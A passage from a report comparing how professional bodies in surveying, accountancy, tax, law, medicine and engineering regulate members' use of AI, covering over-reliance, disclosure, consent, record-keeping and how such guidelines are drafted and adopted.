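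The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also propose that hospitals voluntarily and anonymously report AI safety events to an independent organisation that shares the lessons. RICS, ICMCI and the tax bodies have nothing comparable. Such reports would reveal kinds of error that never reach the newspapers, but they could not show how common those errors are, because the number of unreported events would be unknown. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for healthcare organisations, according to 24x7, but this too assesses an organisation's arrangements and does not test individual clinicians.

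### What they say about over-reliance

A guideline can name over-reliance without addressing it. The Joint Commission and CHAI warn that over-reliance could diminish human judgement and make care less personal, which is a fair concern but a different one from accepting a wrong answer. None of their seven elements of responsible use is devoted to either problem.

The tax guidance defines automation bias correctly, but most of the advice in that section is about a different problem, biased data. It tells members to use trusted sources, avoid loaded prompts and look for output that favours particular groups. An accountant could do all this and still believe a wrong filing deadline, because that error wouldn't favour any group.

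ICMCI comes closest to addressing the problem that the experiments measured, which is deference to AI. It says consultants should advise clients to have decision-makers state an independent view before they see the AI's output, to rotate the people who oversee the system, and to audit past decisions for signs of independent judgement. It also asks consultants to form and keep an independent view in their own work. It gives no evidence that these measures work.

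Under the New Zealand guidance, doctors should note in the patient's record when AI influenced a decision. If they reject an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for care, they should also give their reasons. Following the tool therefore usually takes less writing than overruling it, which could encourage over-reliance. The rule may still be worth having, because a doctor who must justify ignoring a drug warning is less likely to dismiss a correct one. Drafters could avoid the imbalance by asking for a short reason when the decision is important, whether doctors follow or reject the recommendation.

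### Tax and accountancy

The AI guidance for tax work supplements a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT). *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work* (Cattell, 2026) explains that members who do tax work must comply with PCRT and risk discipline if they breach its principles. Under the softer AI guidance, members "should consider" how open to be with clients about AI, for example through a line in the engagement letter. A member who says nothing has not automatically broken a rule, but may have breached the duty of integrity if the silence misleads a client.

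Its most useful feature is a set of worked examples showing ordinary ways for a competent person to go wrong, which general principles would not bring to mind. In one, a member has had good results from a tool built for wealthy non-resident taxpayers and wants to use it for other clients, whose circumstances don't fit its built-in assumptions. In another, a familiar tool is updated, and the member should treat the new version with caution until it has proved at least as good as the old one. A third concerns tax-return software that can prepare and submit a filing with human review switched off.

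Members should also treat AI output as the work of a junior colleague. The comparison encourages scepticism but can mislead, because an AI system's abilities are more uneven than a junior's.

IESBA's code applies to accountants far beyond tax. According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*, the code mainly requires accountants to keep an inquiring mind, guard against automation bias, and protect confidential data from collection to disposal. IESBA (2026) describes the technology changes of December 2024 as principle-based and technology-neutral, and lists automation bias among the provisions the code already had.

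Technology-neutral guidance stays relevant as products change, but readers have to decide how to apply it. In July, IESBA (2026) announced a staff publication organised around characteristics of technology, such as opacity, autonomy and speed, instead of particular products. One characteristic is non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. An auditor still has to work out what that implies for, say, a sample of invoices. IESBA evidently sees the need for more specific help, since it plans practical guidance on particular technologies, starting with AI.

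Five British and Irish accountancy bodies published a more demanding text for consultation in June 2026. CCAB's *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) tells accountants to disclose AI use to clients, state it in the engagement letter, and never put client data into an AI tool without specific consent. The tax guidance deals mainly with consent for publicly available tools. ACCA, ICAEW and ICAS back both texts. If the draft became final unchanged, their members would have to work out whether they should disclose AI use or only consider disclosing it.

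The draft also covers AI agents. Accountants should set limits on what an agent may do, monitor it and be able to stop it. When ordinary safeguards cannot reduce a threat to their ethical duties to an acceptable level, accountants must decline or stop the work.

CCAB used AI to write the draft, partly to provoke discussion. It gave several tools an earlier statement on sanctions as a template, along with the IESBA code and its own ethics group's first draft. The group then combined and revised the results, and technical specialists in the member bodies checked them. The published version still warns that agents should not "beach" (breach) the principles of professional behaviour. Either a person or an AI tool may have introduced the typo, but several layers of review missed it.

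### Medicine, psychology and engineering

Consent to the use of AI is an issue for doctors and psychologists but mostly not for accountants. The Medical Council of New Zealand requires informed consent when AI records a consultation, when identifiable patient data leaves the main medical record or trains a system, and when AI plays a significant role in diagnosis or treatment. Doctors should also tell patients how refusing AI would affect their care. For low-risk uses, a simple statement is enough.

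In psychology, the record of a session may contain things the client has told nobody else, and the therapist's judgement is a large part of the treatment. The American Psychological Association wrote its guidance for psychologists who provide health services. *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (Currier, 2025) quotes the guidance's introduction, which covers tools for decisions, documentation and contact with patients.

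These categories are starting to merge. An academic quoted by the Australian Psychological Society notes that some AI scribes, which psychologists use to write up sessions, now suggest next steps for the client, and she worries that clinicians will rely on these suggestions. A guideline could reasonably have classed scribes as low-risk office software when they only took notes. Guidelines are therefore safer if they classify what a tool does in a given task rather than the product.

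Engineering guidelines place unusual weight on the data given to an AI system. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors expects licensees to have full professional knowledge and control of the work, including the data entered into any AI model, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions. They must also have authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. If an engineer enters the wrong soil strength, the system may do the arithmetic correctly for a foundation that will sink, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

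Other engineering bodies have steadily issued advice, including PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in Newfoundland and Labrador. Some of this advice has little formal force. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed on a national position statement for licensees' "awareness and consideration", but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

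### What general law and management standards add

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that provide AI systems in the European Union and to those who use them at work, including sole practitioners. The Act calls these users "deployers". Three of its articles matter most for professional guidelines.

As first enacted, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission later proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. A professional body that wants trained members should therefore write its own requirement.

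Articles 14 and 26 apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias, since physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

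These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Since the dates have moved once, a guideline should link to the current law instead of stating them.

Most everyday professional uses fall outside the high-risk class. CCAB expects most accounting and audit software to count as limited risk, with duties mainly about transparency. Whether a system is high-risk can depend on who uses it. The Act lists AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not similar software that a lawyer uses to prepare a case.

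Guidelines define "high-risk" differently. ICMCI applies the term to any use that may materially affect people's safety, employment or life opportunities, or that relates to public policy, while the Medical Council of New Zealand applies it to AI that influences clinical decisions. A consultant's use of AI could be high-risk under ICMCI's code but not under EU law. Drafters who need their own category should give it a different name.

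ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation sets a policy, assigns roles, assesses the risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify its management system. The records a large firm keeps for the standard may also meet much of what RICS asks for.

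ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers the management system, not whether a particular valuation or memo is right. Deloitte had review procedures when it delivered its faulty report to the Australian government, but its staff did not follow them. An audit against the standard might have found that habit if it had sampled the right projects. The standard is also a poor fit for a sole practitioner with no management system to certify.

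### One standard for all professions?

Suppose a pension fund buying an office block hires a surveyor and a tax adviser, who both use the same AI system to summarise the leases. The surveyor must tell the fund about this in writing beforehand, but the tax adviser need only consider telling it. If the system misreads a clause, the error may enter both the valuation and the tax advice, and the fund may think each confirms the other. Mixed teams are common, and under a single standard the client would at least get the same information from every adviser.

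Shared tools are another reason for common rules. RICS requires firms to ask suppliers in writing about training data, legal compliance and liability. CCAB wants accountants to press suppliers for "model cards", which set out a system's risks and biases, and the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a model card of their own. Suppliers can easily ignore a letter from a small firm, but they would find it much harder to refuse a questionnaire that every profession used. Common definitions would also make it possible to compare error rates between professions, which can barely be done from the published research.

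A single standard for checking AI output in tax, engineering and medicine would have to be too vague to guide anyone, because errors in these fields are found in different ways. The tax guidance cites *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 case in which a taxpayer representing herself relied on tribunal decisions that AI had invented. A search exposes invented decisions in minutes, but it would not expose a wrong soil strength or a misjudged biopsy.

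Duties differ as well. CCAB warns that an AI agent that makes decisions for an audit client may put the auditor in the position of managing the company they audit. Doctors have no equivalent problem, but they need patients' consent, which auditors rarely do. Harms in medicine can also be harder to undo. The wrong drug may kill a patient, while a client can often correct a tax return after filing it.

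The seven tax bodies offer a more realistic model. ICAEW's *Professional bodies issue AI advice to members* (2026) lists accountants' institutes, tax advisers' bodies and a society of trust and estate practitioners among them. They could agree on one text because their members do the same work under the same tax law and they already shared PCRT. Each body can publish the guidance under its own cover, as AAT did with *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026). Discipline stays separate. According to Tax Adviser's *Updated PCRT and new AI Topical Guidance*, the Taxation Disciplinary Board applies the version of PCRT in force at the time of the incident. IFA, an accountancy body outside the seven, also requires its members to comply with PCRT.

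Ontario's engineering regulator adopted Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) and added a note instructing its members to substitute Ontario law for British Columbia's.

In both cases the bodies shared a text because their members do similar work. This is a reason to write common guidelines for each type of work, such as tax advice or structural design, rather than one standard for every profession. All professions could still share definitions, supplier questionnaires and error-reporting forms, since these depend little on the profession. People who know how the work goes wrong should remain responsible for the rules on checking.

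## Choosing the legal form and getting the guideline adopted

Once a professional body knows what it wants to tell members about AI, it has to decide how binding to make it. More binding texts usually take longer to make and are harder to correct, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months. For most bodies, it makes sense to put lasting duties in a binding text and details about particular tools in guidance they can revise on their own.

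### Four forms, from most to least binding

| Form | Example | Speed | What a breach leads to | How easily it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended conduct rule | California's proposed amendments | Slowest, because a court or government often has to approve it | Discipline, though comments on a rule may only guide its interpretation | Quickly if it describes particular tools, and amending it is slow |
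| Binding standard | RICS standard | Faster, because the body approves it itself | Possible discipline, and use as evidence in court | The body can issue a new edition, but members need notice |
| Formal opinion | ABA Opinion 512 | Faster still, because a committee can issue it | Nothing directly, but it helps to show what a rule requires | Slowly where it explains duties, quickly where it describes tools |
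| Advisory guidance | California's Practical Guidance | Potentially fastest | Nothing directly | Quickly, but it is the easiest form to replace |

Conduct rules are the provisions under which a professional body disciplines its members. In American states, they usually come with numbered comments that explain them. Under California's Rule 1.0, the comments guide interpretation of the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline. An "AI rule" that appears only in a comment is therefore weaker than one in the rules themselves.

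Colorado amended its rules in 2026 without describing any particular tool. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* quotes a new section on scope, under which technology, including AI, "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities". Lawyers may be accountable for violations that result from technology they use "directly or indirectly". Like IESBA's technology-neutral code, this wording should last, but readers have to work out how to apply it.

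The American Bar Association's (ABA) Opinion 512 does not directly bind anyone, because the ABA is a voluntary association that neither licenses nor disciplines lawyers. It publishes Model Rules, which each state can adopt, alter or ignore, and the opinion explains how they apply to generative AI. A lawyer who disregards the opinion can be disciplined only under their own state's rules, and a panel there may or may not find the ABA's reasoning persuasive. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) notes that most states that have addressed AI have also used ethics opinions, which do not always have disciplinary force. The advantage of an opinion is that the ABA could advise lawyers across the country without waiting for fifty state courts to act.

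Advisory guidance can be long and carefully prepared. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long and went through seven versions. The association's House of Delegates approved it on 31 October 2026, but the association doesn't license New York's lawyers, so the guidelines are advisory and the courts' conduct rules remain binding.

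### The steps from mandate to review

Whatever the form, the work follows roughly the same order:

1. Get a mandate from whoever must approve the text, and settle which form it may take. A committee that drafts a new rule when the court wanted a comment will have to start again.
2. Appoint a working group that includes people from small firms, someone who understands the technology and someone who can speak for clients. Publish their employers and financial interests.
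3. List the duties members already have and note what AI changes about each. This shows which proposals are new duties and which only explain old ones.
4. Write a draft and have a sole practitioner try it on a real job, timing the paperwork.
5. Consult members and the public, as the Civil Justice Council in England and Wales has done on AI in court documents.
6. Revise the draft and publish the reason for each change, along with the reasons for rejecting the main objections.
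7. Take the text to the board and, where the law requires it, the court.
8. Allow a notice period before the text takes effect, so that members can change their contracts and procedures.
9. Set a review date, and name the person who will start the review.

The RICS and California cases show how much the result depends on the first two steps and the last two.

### RICS: a standard with "must" in almost every provision

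RICS's own Standards and Regulation Board oversees the standards for its members worldwide, so RICS did not need a court's permission to adopt its AI standard. Pullinger and Rowlands wrote the standard with a working group of eight, six of them surveyors. The surveyors' employers included Savills, a large property adviser; Legal and General Surveying Services; and Omega RE, a small firm. The other two members were a barrister, Matthew Lavy, and an independent expert on AI policy, Sophia Adams-Bhatti, who co-chaired the group. Nobody on the published list appears to represent home buyers, who depend on surveyors' reports.

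In RICS standards, "must" marks a mandatory requirement, while "should" marks recommended practice, which members may depart from if they achieve the same result or a better one. This lets drafters be strict about a result while leaving the method open. But nearly all the working provisions in the AI standard use "must", even the one requiring a quarterly review of each firm's risk register. A firm that found a better way to track AI risks would still breach the standard if it kept no register.

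A breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. RICS takes its standards into account when it decides whether a member acted appropriately and with reasonable competence, and it expects judges to do the same. The courts may matter more than the disciplinary panel. If a client sues over a bad valuation that relied on AI, the lack of a written reliability decision would be evidence of carelessness, while a well-kept file would help the surveyor's defence.

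RICS published the standard in September 2025 and brought it into force on 9 March 2026, giving members about six months to prepare. During that time it explained the text, for example at a panel discussion in December. According to RICS (2026), the supporting materials include case studies from six areas of surveying, a sample for risk management and a note for firms to give clients. Six months is long enough to write a policy and question suppliers, but perhaps not to leave a long software contract if the supplier's answers are poor.

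At the panel, Paul Beeston of the construction consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall called the pace of change the profession's greatest challenge. He said technology moves faster than firms can change their processes, and staff often want to use a tool before the firm has finished vetting it. The standard requires firms to record when they will next review each AI system, but it gives no date for a review of its own text.

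### California: two drafts and a narrow mandate

California's process began on 22 August 2025, when its Supreme Court, which has the final say on lawyers' conduct rules, sent a letter to the State Bar, which licenses and regulates the state's lawyers. The Court directed the State Bar to consider moving principles from its 2023 AI guidance into the comments on the rules, and to consider adding guidance on AI agents. The Court's stated purpose was to ensure that lawyers know about the existing guidance, so it was seeking publicity more than new duties. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the letter.

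The State Bar's ethics committee (COPRAC) reconvened its AI working group and added outside experts. The group watched live demonstrations of AI agents and reviewed what had changed since 2023. On 13 March 2026 the committee approved new or amended comments on six rules, without changing the rules themselves, and invited responses until 4 May. It also emailed every lawyer in the state about hallucinations and the consultation. On 12 June it approved a revised draft, with a second comment period that ended on 6 August.

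The table compares the March wording with the June revision. The March wording comes from the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules* (2026) and LawSites, and the June revision comes from the summary in the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | March draft | June draft | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
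| 1.1 Competence | Independently review, verify and exercise judgement on any output used for a client | Exercise judgement over "all aspects" of the use, including inputs, and verify authorities cited to clients and others | Covers more of the work but drops the duty to verify every output |
| 1.4 Communication | Inform the client when AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the representation | Evaluate what the duty to inform requires in the circumstances | Removes the fixed trigger |
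| 1.6 Confidentiality | Avoid a "material risk" that a system or its users will access, keep or use information improperly | Avoid a "substantial risk" of improper use, considering factors such as data retention and security | Raises the threshold and explains how to apply it |
| 3.3, 5.1 and 5.3 | Verify authorities cited to courts, set firm policies and instruct staff | Same | None |

The State Bar attributes the revisions to public comments, but its notice does not give a reason for each one. The competence rule was probably revised because the March wording made no exception for routine or low-stakes tasks, as LawSites had pointed out. Read literally, that wording would have required a lawyer to verify an AI system's suggestions even for an email rescheduling a client meeting. The June wording is closer to the ABA's position that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

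However, Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, objected that "all aspects" could cover hidden computations that no lawyer can inspect. Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer who wrote in a personal capacity, proposed limiting the duty to "material aspects" and making review proportionate to the risk. He also wanted a definite trigger for informing clients, because without one, cautious lawyers would disclose every routine use and others would disclose nothing. His proposed trigger is almost the same as the one the committee had just deleted. The committee had not published its reasons for the deletion, so he could not answer them.

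### What has happened since the June draft

The State Bar's Board of Trustees approved new advisory guidance in May 2026, almost nine months after the Court's letter, but left the rule amendments for a later meeting. After the Board approves them, the State Bar has to petition the Supreme Court, which decides by order. California Courts Newsroom's *California Supreme Court Amends Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) describes this last step for a different amendment, on how lawyers may solicit clients, which the Court approved in April. On 3 September, the same newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) still described new AI rules as upcoming. Neither the Board nor the Court appears to have adopted the AI amendments by early December.

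In the meantime, the legislature passed Senate Bill 574. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026). The law forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. Legislators had seen what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) calls "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges relied on AI carelessly. The State Bar took no official position when its executive director appeared before an Assembly committee, but it requested an amendment about ethics complaints, as Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* reports.

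California's lawyers may soon have to apply two tests before entering information into an AI system. Under the draft comment on confidentiality, a lawyer weighs how likely the system is to misuse the information. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), the statute bars lawyers from entering nonpublic information, however unlikely misuse is, unless access to it is restricted to themselves and authorised people who must keep it confidential. The statute's list of personal identifying information even includes the parties' phone numbers. It now seems the State Bar should at least add the short comment Morris suggested, explaining that duties under statutes and court rules apply in addition to professional duties.

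The statute's rule on citations came almost word for word from *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California appeal court wrote that court papers should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) quotes the passage. The legislature kept "personally" and "verified" but left out "read", although Morris's summary of the July version of the bill still mentions personal reading. A lawyer could now argue that running a citation through checking software is enough, so drafters who borrow wording should understand the purpose of each word.

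### Whether AI needs new rules

The best argument for relying on existing duties is that they have worked in the cases so far. Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata* without an AI rule. In April 2026, California's State Bar publicised three disciplinary matters involving AI misuse and fabricated authorities. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, a State Bar judge also refused to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent, AI-drafted authorities to an alternative discipline programme. California had no AI-specific conduct rule at the time. COPRAC itself thinks guidance and comments are enough until generative AI raises problems that the existing rules don't address.

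Midpage argued that if a comment on candour singles out citations from AI, lawyers may infer that they can be less careful with others. A wrong citation copied from a colleague's old brief misleads the court just as badly. Morris objects to a separate AI rule because it would depend on a definition of the technology that soon goes out of date, whereas the duties of competence and candour don't depend on such a definition.

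The best argument for new rules is that the old duties are vague about method, so it would be unfair to discipline a member for leaving out a step that no rule mentions. If a professional body believes that a quarterly review of the risk register prevents harm, it has to require one explicitly.

Consistency is a good practical reason to amend the rules. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the Model Rules. If states adopted it, a lawyer who practises in several of them would have fewer texts to reconcile. LawSites argues that some people consider an amendment unnecessary but many lawyers have been proving them wrong. That argument is less convincing, because a lawyer who files invented cases has already broken a clear rule, and it isn't obvious that a second one would have stopped them.

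Drafters can settle most of this dispute by asking, for each proposed requirement, whether a disciplinary panel could fairly punish a member for ignoring it under the existing rules. If so, an opinion or advisory guidance is enough to explain it. If not, the requirement is new and needs a binding text, with consultation and notice. A duty to confirm that a cited case exists clearly needs only guidance, while a duty to keep an AI risk register needs a binding text. By this test, most of what California proposed could have stayed in guidance, but RICS was right to use a binding standard for its record-keeping requirements.

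### How adoption goes wrong

Small firms may be unable to comply. RICS requires at least six kinds of information from the supplier of each AI tool that has a material effect on the work, so a surveyor who runs a regulated firm alone and uses three such tools from three suppliers has to make at least 18 requests. The surveyor must also assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for each task, keep a register of systems, write a policy, train every year and review the risk register four times a year. A firm with five hundred surveyors has much the same paperwork but more people to share it.

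RICS has eased this burden a little. A standing written statement can replace a separate assessment for every job, and firms may add AI to their existing policies instead of writing new ones. But a firm that still finds the burden too great can either give up AI or use it without telling anyone, and undisclosed use is worse for clients than a lighter standard would have been. There are no figures yet on how many firms do either. Nella Pang, who runs Omega RE and sat on the working group, says AI allows small firms like hers to compete with global ones, so driving them away from it would put them at a disadvantage. Completed examples of each document would probably help them more than further explanation of the rules.

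Guidelines also become outdated as technology changes, even when they are only advisory. California published its first AI guidance in November 2023 as a "living document", but did not replace it until May 2026. The largest addition was a section on AI agents, which were already doing legal work by then. The State Bar was free to revise the guidance sooner, but did so only after a letter from the Supreme Court. A review date therefore needs a specific person responsible for it.

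Definitions go out of date fastest. The new California statute covers systems that generate synthetic content resembling their training data. Software that only ranks documents by relevance might fall outside that definition, even though a bad ranking could hide a letter that decides a case. The legislature would have to pass another law to cover it. The State Bar's draft comments apply to technology in general, though critics such as Stephens, in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, complain that they leave out agents.

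Vendors also try to influence the wording, sometimes with good arguments. Midpage, which sells AI research software to more than 300 law firms, advised the State Bar to keep the rule comments neutral between technologies, because comments are hard to amend, and to put details about tools in the guidance. That advice is sound, and Midpage's proposed wording would have applied equally to every research method, but the committee left its comment on candour unchanged.

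Midpage's other request was more self-interested. It wanted the guidance to distinguish tools that retrieve real documents before answering, as its own product does, from tools that answer without looking anything up. The company could cite the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which the retrieval tool produced fewer invented citations. It did not mention that a real source can also make a wrong answer more believable, as apparently happened with the dermatologists who read CORA's citations. Guidance that recommends retrieval tools should include both findings.

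A supplier's influence is much harder to discount when it helped write the first draft than when it sent a letter to a public consultation, where readers can see who sent it. Professional bodies need technical advice, but they can get it by inviting suppliers to demonstrate their tools and answer questions, and leave the drafting to people who don't sell AI tools. Large professional firms also have an interest, since rules they can afford to follow may keep out smaller competitors. RICS at least listed the employers of its working group in the standard, so RICS members can judge the group's interests for themselves.

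## Deciding which uses of AI are covered, allowed or forbidden

A guideline works best when it covers any use of AI that can affect the substance of the client's work. It still needs to define AI, but a definition alone is a poor way to decide which uses are covered because ordinary office software now includes AI.

RICS uses the OECD's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers spam filters and phone keyboards. California's 2026 guidance for lawyers, which Mohebbi and Brewer put before the State Bar's trustees, would include even a pocket calculator if read literally, because it extends to "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions".

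Professionals often don't know which of their tools contain AI. According to RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, suppliers tend to call a whole product "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use AI. In building-design software, AI may detect clashes, such as a pipe drawn through a beam, while the rest is conventional code. Under a rule that covered all AI, a surveyor would have to check every program in the office, and check again after each update. Narrow definitions cover too little. The Californian statute, for example, may miss software that ranks documents.

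### The test of material use

The RICS standard applies only to AI outputs that have a material impact on the surveying service. A surveyor first asks whether the output could influence the service, and then what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. Pullinger and Rowlands explain that material outputs typically affect how the surveyor's work is "rendered meaningful", but their examples are clearer: a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on in a report, a draft of all or much of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. The last example applies the test most broadly, because the client never sees anything the AI wrote. The AI only directs the surveyor's attention, but a fault in a part nobody inspects will go unreported.

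ICMCI's code for consultants applies to any AI system that "materially influences advice, analysis, decisions or deliverables". RICS uses similar wording but starts from whether an output can influence the work, not whether it does. Under ICMCI's wording, a consultant who read an AI forecast and rejected it could argue that it had influenced nothing. RICS's wording is safer because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the pathologists who drifted towards the AI's estimates showed.

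During RICS's consultation, respondents asked for a tighter definition of material impact. RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that the working group saw a need for "vague phrasing to allow regulatory flexibility" and added only a short explanation. As a result, RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision on whether a use was material, and a surveyor may not find out until someone complains.

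After complaints about paperwork, the group also decided that firms need to record only the uses they judge material. This spares small firms some work, but a firm that wrongly excludes a use leaves no record of why. Firms could solve this with little extra work by keeping a single page that lists the uses they treat as incidental, with a reason for each.

### Five uses under the test

Spell-checking is incidental as long as the tool only corrects spelling. Many spell-checkers now also rewrite sentences, and changing "the tenant must repair the roof" to "the tenant should repair the roof" changes the advice. ICMCI exempts "routine productivity tools" from individual disclosure, but a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot can fix commas in one paragraph and write the recommendation in the next. RICS instead classifies uses by task. It treats booking rooms with AI as incidental, but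 says that using AI to write emails to clients may be material.

**Summarising a lease** is material if the adviser relies on the summary. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust warn in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that a summary can miss how an unusual break clause (which lets a party end the lease early) affects the client. RICS's building example suggests that the use is still material when the adviser uses the summary only to choose which clauses to read, since the summary determined where they looked. The strongest case for calling the use incidental is when the adviser reads the whole lease first and uses the summary to check their notes, but that saves little time.

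**Transcribing a consultation** may or may not be a material use, depending on what the doctor does with the transcript. A transcript kept as a backup has little influence on care. But if the doctor writes the clinical note from it, the use is plainly material, because one misheard word can turn "I can't take penicillin" into "I can". Recording also raises questions of confidentiality and consent, even when nobody reads the transcript, so a guideline should apply its confidentiality rules to every use, material or not. The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline for recording, transcribing and summarising conversations.

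**Drafting an opinion** with AI is material under both texts, even if the professional rewrites most of the draft, because the first version tends to determine which questions the opinion addresses. ICMCI permits AI drafting if the consultant reviews and verifies the result.

**An AI agent that completes a file overnight** also meets the test easily, but the test was designed for outputs, and an agent can also act. For example, an agent preparing a valuation might email a tenant to ask about the rent and reveal that the building is for sale. That may harm the client even if the valuation is unchanged. Guidelines therefore need separate rules about what agents may do.

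### The records that follow

Once a use is material, RICS requires a written trail.

| Record | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the use is material | The conclusion and the reasons for it | When the member or firm decides |
| Assessment of the tool | Why AI is the most appropriate tool, given the task, the alternatives, data risks, likely errors and bias, and any information on environmental and stakeholder impact | Before using the system |
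| Register of systems | Each system, its purpose, when the firm first used it and when it will next review it | Maintained throughout |
| Risk register | Each risk, its likelihood and impact, the plan to reduce it, how much risk the firm accepts, and a rating such as red, amber or green | Reviewed at least quarterly |
| Supplier enquiries | The firm's written questions, the answers, and how far anyone has tested the system in practice | Before procurement |

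The assessment is useful because AI may not be the best tool. RICS observes that people often overstate AI's value when something simpler would do. For example, a firm can total the rents in a schedule with a spreadsheet. On environmental grounds, ICMCI also says consultants should not use AI where a less resource-intensive method would give comparable results, unless they have a clear professional reason.

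Some respondents asked RICS to replace the risk register with a general duty to be aware of risks. The working group refused, arguing that a register makes firms consider how to reduce each risk, while awareness does not. This is a good argument if firms write entries specific enough to act on, such as "The summary may miss a break clause, so the surveyor searches every lease for termination rights" rather than "AI may be inaccurate".

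The group's defence of the quarterly review is weaker. Respondents had suggested less frequent reviews, perhaps twice a year, and paperwork matched to the risk of each tool. The group answered that quarterly reviews by a risk committee are common, but a sole practitioner has no committee. It also rejected a risk-based approach as too subjective to regulate, although the material-use test already depends on the surveyor's judgement. It reasoned that every material use is high-risk, which treats a summary of a parking licence as if it carried the same risk as an opinion on a tower's structure. A guideline could keep a single register and require quarterly reviews only for systems that change often or whose errors could cause serious loss.

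### Questions for suppliers, and what to do when they don't answer

RICS firms must ask suppliers about an AI system's environmental impact, who took part in its development, compliance with data and confidentiality laws, permission to use personal data and content, the quality of the training data, and the supplier's liability. None of these questions covers how often the system makes mistakes on the kind of task the firm would use it for, and RICS doesn't clearly require firms to find out for themselves. Firms must record the extent of practical testing, but apparently they could record that they did none. Anyone who borrows the list should add questions about error rates, whether the supplier keeps customers' data or trains on it, and whether the supplier gives notice before the underlying model changes.

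If a supplier will not answer, the firm must follow up in writing where necessary, work out what risks the missing information creates, and enter them in the risk register. It may then go ahead. RICS suggests that firms look for public information about the system and, in some cases, take legal or data protection advice. The working group called this exception "large and sufficient". It is realistic, but it also means that a firm never has to reject a tool just because the supplier will not answer.

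A better guideline would attach a consequence to each question the supplier leaves unanswered. If the supplier won't say whether it trains on customers' data, the firm should not enter confidential information. If it won't provide an error rate, the firm can estimate one by running the tool on twenty leases its own surveyors have already summarised. That test would expose only fairly frequent errors, but it would still be more informative than a brochure. If environmental data is missing, the firm can just record the gap in the register, since RICS accepts that such information is sparse.

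### Confidential information

RICS forbids firms to upload private and confidential data to an AI system unless the "affected stakeholders" have given express written consent in advance. The firm must also have taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload poses no unacceptable risk. This check is valuable because consent does not make an insecure system safe.

The consent requirement is much harder to follow. RICS counts personal data as private and confidential, so the requirement covers a lease that names an individual tenant. A surveyor valuing a parade of twenty shops might need consent from twenty shopkeepers, some of them in dispute with the landlord. RICS's *Client information note*, which explains the standard to clients, mentions only the client's consent. Most firms will probably follow the note, but only the standard is binding, and RICS should make the two consistent.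 Anonymising the leases first would avoid the problem in principle, though a shop's address often identifies its tenant.

The ABA's Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a "self-learning" tool, one that learns from what users type and could reveal it in answers to other people. According to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*, standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* adds that lawyers don't need consent to use such a tool for ideas if they enter no client information.

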